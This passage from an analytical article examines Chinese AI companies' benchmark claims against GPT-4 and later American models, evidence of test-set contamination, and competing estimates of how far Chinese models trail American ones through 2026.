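| HumanEval (coding) | 72.0 | 67.0 | not given | 100% |
| AlignBench (answers in Chinese) | 7.88 | 7.53 | 8.01 | 105% |
| LongBench (long documents) | 81.1 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 114% |

GPT-4 leads in five of the first six tests, so Zhang's "approaching" was a fair description. GPT-4 also followed instructions better, with GLM-4 reaching 85% to 90% of its scores. These percentages are open to the same objection as iFlytek's 91%, but Zhipu printed the scores, so readers could do the arithmetic themselves. On MMLU, 94% of GPT-4's score means about 36% more mistakes. On HumanEval, Zhipu understated its result, since GLM-4's 72.0 is 107% of GPT-4's 67.0.

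The percentages in the last two rows make GLM-4 look better because Zhipu calculated them from the older GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 Turbo had been available for two months, and Zhipu listed its scores too. GLM-4 reached 98% of GPT-4 Turbo's score on both tests, compared with 105% and 114% of GPT-4's.

Another slide pairs Zhipu's products with OpenAI's: ChatGLM with ChatGPT, CogView with the image generator DALL·E, CodeGeeX with the coding model Codex, and GLM-4 with GPT-4. This is 对标 in its ordinary business sense. Maginative's *Zhipu AI Unveils Next-Gen Foundation Model GLM-4, Claims Performance Comparable to GPT-4* warned that Zhipu would have to shake off the idea that it was "merely an OpenAI copycat". By June, Zhipu's claim was stronger. *ChatGLM: A Family of Large Language Models* (2024), a technical report from Zhipu and Tsinghua, states that GLM-4 "closely rivals or outperforms GPT-4"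 on general tests, including MMLU and MATH.

### Yi-Large's six benchmarks

01.AI belongs to Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business. On 13 May 2024 it launched Yi-Large and claimed that the model beat GPT-4 on six benchmarks. KrASIA (2024) named only two of the six in its report of the launch: GPQA, which tests graduate-level reasoning, and AlignBench. It described both as parts of SuperCLUE, although they are separate benchmarks, and gave no scores for either. Beating GPT-4 on AlignBench was not much of a distinction by then, since GLM-4 had done so in January and still finished behind GPT-4 Turbo.

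01.AI had better evidence from AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking run by Stanford researchers. An AI judge compares pairs of answers, and the researchers correct the results for length because such judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yi-Large came second in English, behind GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model than the original GPT-4. 01.AI's six wins were over "GPT-4", which could have meant the older model. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on the same day.

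Yi-Large was also cheap for developers, at 20 yuan (about $2.70) per million tokens, less than a third of GPT-4 Turbo's price. The lower price would matter more to many customers than a few points on GPQA.

### What outside testers found

SuperBench, the Tsinghua test of 14 models, came out in April 2024, too early to include SenseChat V5 and Yi-Large, but it included GLM-4. The university's foundation model research centre ran it with the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory. The centre was not a neutral judge of Zhipu. In *GLM*, the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie (2024) presented the GLM models as his team's own work on slides that carry the centre's name.

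The South China Morning Post reported that GLM-4 and Ernie 4.0 were the best Chinese models but that GPT-4 and Claude 3 were ahead overall, with "obvious gaps" in coding and in carrying out tasks in realistic settings. The centre's ties to Zhipu give some reason to doubt GLM-4's high place among Chinese models, but they can't explain why the researchers ranked American models above it, which makes the overall result more believable.

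Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, covered the same report but concentrated on Baidu's successes and did not mention any area in which GPT-4 led. It reported that Ernie had tied with Claude 3 for first place in mathematics, while the two GPT-4 models, one of them GPT-4 Turbo, came fourth and fifth. In Chinese comprehension, Ernie beat GLM-4 by 0.41 points and the GPT-4 models by more than a point.

*General LLMs* (2024), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, is more useful on versions because it lists the exact models tested, including GPT-4 as of June 2023 (gpt-4-0613) and GPT-4 Turbo as of November 2023 (gpt-4-1106-preview). The Chinese test, from January 2024, had more than 1,700 questions, some of them from unpublished university exams. People marked the open-ended answers. The school then combined the results, with language counting for about 41%, exam subjects 32% and safety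 27%.

| Model | Language | Exam subjects | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.0 | 80.03 | 73.07 | 68.25 | 74.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.59 | 67.82 | 67.25 | 73.66 |
| GPT-4 | 80.60 | 65.79 | 59.00 | 69.95 |
| SenseTime (nova-ptc-xl-v1) | 71.29 | 63.07 | 63.65 | 66.56 |
| Zhipu (ChatGLM3-6B) | 70.38 | 48.00 | 62.90 | 61.13 |

Ernie's first place depended on the weights, which came from a survey of nine professionals. If language had counted for 60% and the other two parts for 20% each, GPT-4 Turbo would have won by about 0.3 points. The choice of judge mattered even more. On four of the language tasks, the researchers also used an adapted version of GPT-3.5 to compare answers, and it ranked both Zhipu's small ChatGLM3-6B and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. The researchers suspected that the judge still favoured answers like its own.

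In HKU Business School's English test of February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was the only one of 16 models to score above 80. GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0 scored between 73 and 78. SenseTime's model scored between 67 and 70, about level with GPT-3.5, and Zhipu's scored below the average of 66.25.

Neither test settles the three companies' claims. SenseTime's entry was an older model, Zhipu's had only six billion parameters and was never meant to compete with GPT-4, and 01.AI had no entry at all. SenseTime started the year seven points behind GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese and further behind in English, so it would have had to improve very fast to catch up by April. SuperCLUE's result suggests that it matched or nearly matched GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese, but there is no comparable outside result for English.

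### The same tricks in America

Chan's article is about American companies, which he found making much the same comparisons. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it advertised an MMLU score of 86.8 against GPT-4's 86.4. The GPT-4 score was a year old, and Zhipu had relied on the same old numbers two months earlier. Chan found that Claude lost to GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. OpenAI got GPT-4o's advertised score of 88.7 with step-by-step reasoning but showed it beside rivals' scores obtained without it. A caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but obscured this difference. OpenAI also showed only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the rest.

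None of this makes the Chinese comparisons any more accurate, and the conclusions drawn from the American ones were sometimes true anyway. From his own use, Chan thought Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model available when it launched. ChinaTalk's testers, also judging from their own use, said only that SenseChat was close.

Chan advises readers to distrust the headline and look at the specific claim, which is "almost always correct", and to give little weight to differences below one point. SenseChat's 0.9-point lead on SuperCLUE is below that limit. Its 1.15-point lead on MMLU is just above it, but Chan adds that differences in method can outweigh small leads. SenseTime's two MMLU scores were probably accurate as OpenCompass results, and the problem was the company's claim above them that the model "outperforms GPT-4 Turbo".

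## Whether models had trained on the tests, and how far China was behind

### C-Eval and its leaderboard

C-Eval, one of the three benchmarks behind SenseTime's "very close" claim of 2023, was only months old when the company made it. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that May, with 13,948 multiple-choice questions from middle-school to professional level. GPT-4 averaged 68.7%, and no other model passed 60%. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude came next, so the top three models on this Chinese exam were all American. On a harder subset of maths, physics and chemistry questions, GPT-4 scored 54.9%, while most models did little better than guessing.

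By 25 June, ChatGLM2, a Chinese model from Zhipu and Tsinghua, was first on the public C-Eval leaderboard with a score of 71.1. The score alone could not show whether ChatGLM2 was better than GPT-4 in general or only on this test.

To reduce the risk that models had already trained on the questions, Huang and colleagues avoided the national exams and took most of their material from mock exams and small local ones, often in PDF or Word files. They also kept the answers to the 12,342 test questions private, so developers had to submit a model's answers to a website to get a score. But developers had the questions, so a company could have paid people to answer them, or asked GPT-4, and trained its model on the results. There is no evidence that ChatGLM2's developers did this. Developers could also choose whether to appear on the leaderboard, and a company with a poor score had reason to stay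 off it. Huang and colleagues had meant the test mainly to give developers quick feedback on their models' weaknesses, rather than to rank models.

Kunlun trained a 13-billion-parameter model partly on exam-style questions, as Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) described in *Skywork*. The first stage of training used general text, mostly web pages. The second added exercises with solutions, from primary school to postgraduate level, including national exam questions. They acknowledged that these exercises were closely related to C-Eval and similar benchmarks and could directly improve results on them. The model trained on the exercises did better on some tests but was worse at predicting ordinary prose. This is close to what critics meant by 刷榜, although Kunlun published its method.

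### Looking for leaked questions

The Skywork report also introduced a way to detect leaked questions, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory used again in its InternLM2 report. It relies on loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text token by token and gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the loss over n tokens is

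L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A model that has memorised a passage gives each correct token a probability near 1, so its loss is near 0.

The researchers compared losses on three sets of school maths problems. Two came from GSM8K, a benchmark with separate training and test questions. The third was a reference set of new problems in the same style, which GPT-4 had written and the models could not have seen. The comparison uses two differences:

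Δ1 = L_test − L_ref

Δ2 = L_test − L_train

If the test questions have leaked, the model predicts them better than the new ones, and Δ1 is low, typically below zero. A high Δ2 means that the model has overfitted to the training split and predicts the training questions much better than the test questions.

For Qwen-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the losses were 1.33 on the test questions, 1.20 on the new ones and 0.78 on the training questions, so Δ1 is 0.13 and Δ2 is 0.55. These losses mean that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 26%, 30% and 46% respectively. The loss was slightly higher on the test questions than on the new ones, whereas a leak would have made it lower. Alibaba had apparently trained the model heavily on the training questions, which is allowed but makes the GSM8K score a poorer guide to how the model handles other maths. The method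 could miss a small leak, because GPT-4's prose may be more predictable than a person's, which would lower the loss on the new questions.

Rewording the questions is a more direct check. When Liu and colleagues (2024) reworded exam questions, Baichuan2-7B's accuracy in the social sciences fell from 0.599 to 0.335, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. A model that understood the original questions should not lose so much accuracy, but careless rewording can make a question ambiguous or change its right answer, which may explain part of the fall.

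In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues compared models' results on GSM8K with their results on GSM1k, a newly written set of similar problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral were among the families that did worse on the new problems, so overfitting was not limited to Chinese models.

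Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-7B were small models that anyone could download. The loss test needs a model's token probabilities, and outsiders did not have the weights of Ernie 4.0, Spark 4.0 or SenseChat V5. The joke about memorising the questions was plausible for models of the period, but these studies don't prove that any flagship model a company presented as GPT-4's equal had memorised them.

### Whole test sets from memory

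Much stronger evidence of leaked tests appeared in November 2026. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Base models normally continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers counted a leak only if the model reproduced another test question in full, with any answer options and the reference answer, and none of this was in the prompt.

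Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. It often continued through a test in the original order, and in one programming problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble". A model is unlikely to do that unless the test was in its training data.

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks.

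| Base model | Company | HumanEval leaked | Original average | Average after marking leaks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Correcting for leaked problems drops Ernie from first place to last. Its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, which can't be a fair measure of its programming, because it might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The study also doesn't show that anyone at Baidu added the tests to the training data on purpose, since copies circulate online. Still, the result is awkward for a company whose founder had told staff not to compete for rankings. Tencent and DeepSeek lose less than 1.5 points each, so leaks on Baidu's scale were avoidable.

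Because all four models are Chinese, the study doesn't show whether American models are less contaminated with test data. The leading American companies don't publish the base models behind their flagships, so outsiders can't run the same test on them.

Qin and colleagues also repeated two earlier checks on finished assistants. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, solved 83.8% of a set of 89 coding tasks but only 68.0% after other researchers had changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changed tasks may have been harder. In the other check, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden marking program on nine of 63 tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave the four vocal ranges that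 the marking program checked, although the task had not mentioned any. This example is weakened by the fact that standard vocal ranges are in any harmony textbook. The difference between the two versions of Kimi is stronger evidence, though an AI judge did the counting.

### Two years or seven months

In 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said China was about two years behind the United States in AI. This was a businessman's judgement rather than a measurement, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap, since Alibaba was selling Chinese models.

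On Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark results, every leading model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, so it was always shorter than Tsai's two years.

The index also shows that Chinese developers passed GPT-4. The original model of March 2023 scores 125.8, and the GPT-4o of November 2024 scores 129.8. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scores 139.3. But OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 146.8, and the best Chinese models were still at about 145 that December.

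The gap also depends on the subject. In the University of Hong Kong's 2025 tests, ByteDance's Doubao led in Chinese text reasoning, while GPT-5 was clearly ahead on olympiad problems.

### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* went further and concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The evidence is from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a gap of 2.7%.

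On a chess-style rating scale, a 39-point lead means that the stronger model should win about 56 of every 100 votes, leaving ties aside, so the two models are close. The percentage gap means little, however, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any change in voters' preferences. In May 2023 GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a small free model, by only 15.2% on the same scale, although it should have won nearly three in four votes against it.

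Votes also measure what people notice in a conversation. Two models can write equally pleasant answers to an everyday question even if only one of them could repair a large program. Stanford HAI itself cautioned that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect a model's adaptation to the site.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had narrowed to around 3%, "the lowest on record". That can't have been a record low on the Arena scale, where Stanford had found gaps of 2.7% in March and 0.4% in February 2025.

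### CAISI's eight months

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

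CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

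The individual results are less uniform than the single figure suggests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
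| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition maths) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's model beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, trails it by at most five points on two, and falls far behind only on the first three. CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. The three bad results therefore make up half the total weight, while the three maths tests make up a fifth. With different weights the gap would be smaller. CAISI answers part of this objection by saying that it committed to the tests in advance and did not choose them for their results.

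CAISI created PortBench and has not made it public, so outsiders can't check whether it is fair. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips for China, so it has a stake in the result. It estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. None of the nine tests measures ability in Chinese, which many of the 2023 and 2024 claims were about. However, CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, so careless testing is unlikely to explain the results.

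DeepSeek's model did badly on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the two tests that CAISI had kept away from possible training data. Differences in what the tests measure probably explain more of the gap than leaked questions do, although the pattern looks like contamination. All three models in the table score above 90% on the maths tests, which are now too easy to separate them, while PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 still can. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash was also one of the two cleaner models in the November study.

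In July CAISI examined GLM-5.2, released in June by Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of four months. This time CAISI left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weak areas, so the drop in the gap from eight months to six may not be progress.

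Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. For the maths tests CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. But CAISI ran the American models without some of the safety filters that ordinary customers face, so the comparison includes capabilities that customers could not always use.

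### Kimi K3 and a few weeks

Estimates of how far China was behind diverged further after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model's results with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

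Kimi K3 did lead the world in one area, web page code, where it scored 1,679 in Arena's votes, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. But the AI news site The Decoder contrasted this with Kimi K3's result on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert maths problems. It solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

Moonshot published its own results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and that none tested hacking or serious mathematics. As in 2024, a company could make its model look better by choosing which subjects to test, but this time even Moonshot's own table showed Fable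 5 ahead.

scaling01 then measured the gap on two indexes. On the one from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, although this was a preliminary score that the commentator had calculated from the few results available. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers had improved quickly at both. Epoch AI's index also takes account of how hard each benchmark is. The second estimate is close to another of Epoch AI's findings, that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, but that comparison leaves out China's closed models and includes other countries' open ones.

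These figures all measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. If American progress has sped up, the gap is longer when measured by how long China will take to reach today's American level. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until March 2027. That 11-month gap is a forecast that depends on the trends continuing.

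At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added realistic software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private tests to its index. The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先?* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), wrote that Kimi had ranked fourth on the old version. On the new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, was 12th with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in first place. Newer American models had come out in the meantime, so the change of tests explains only part of the fall. Qi thought the new tests were reasonable and might have exposed weaknesses that the old ones had missed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the model that had lost nearly 16 points when researchers altered familiar coding tasks.
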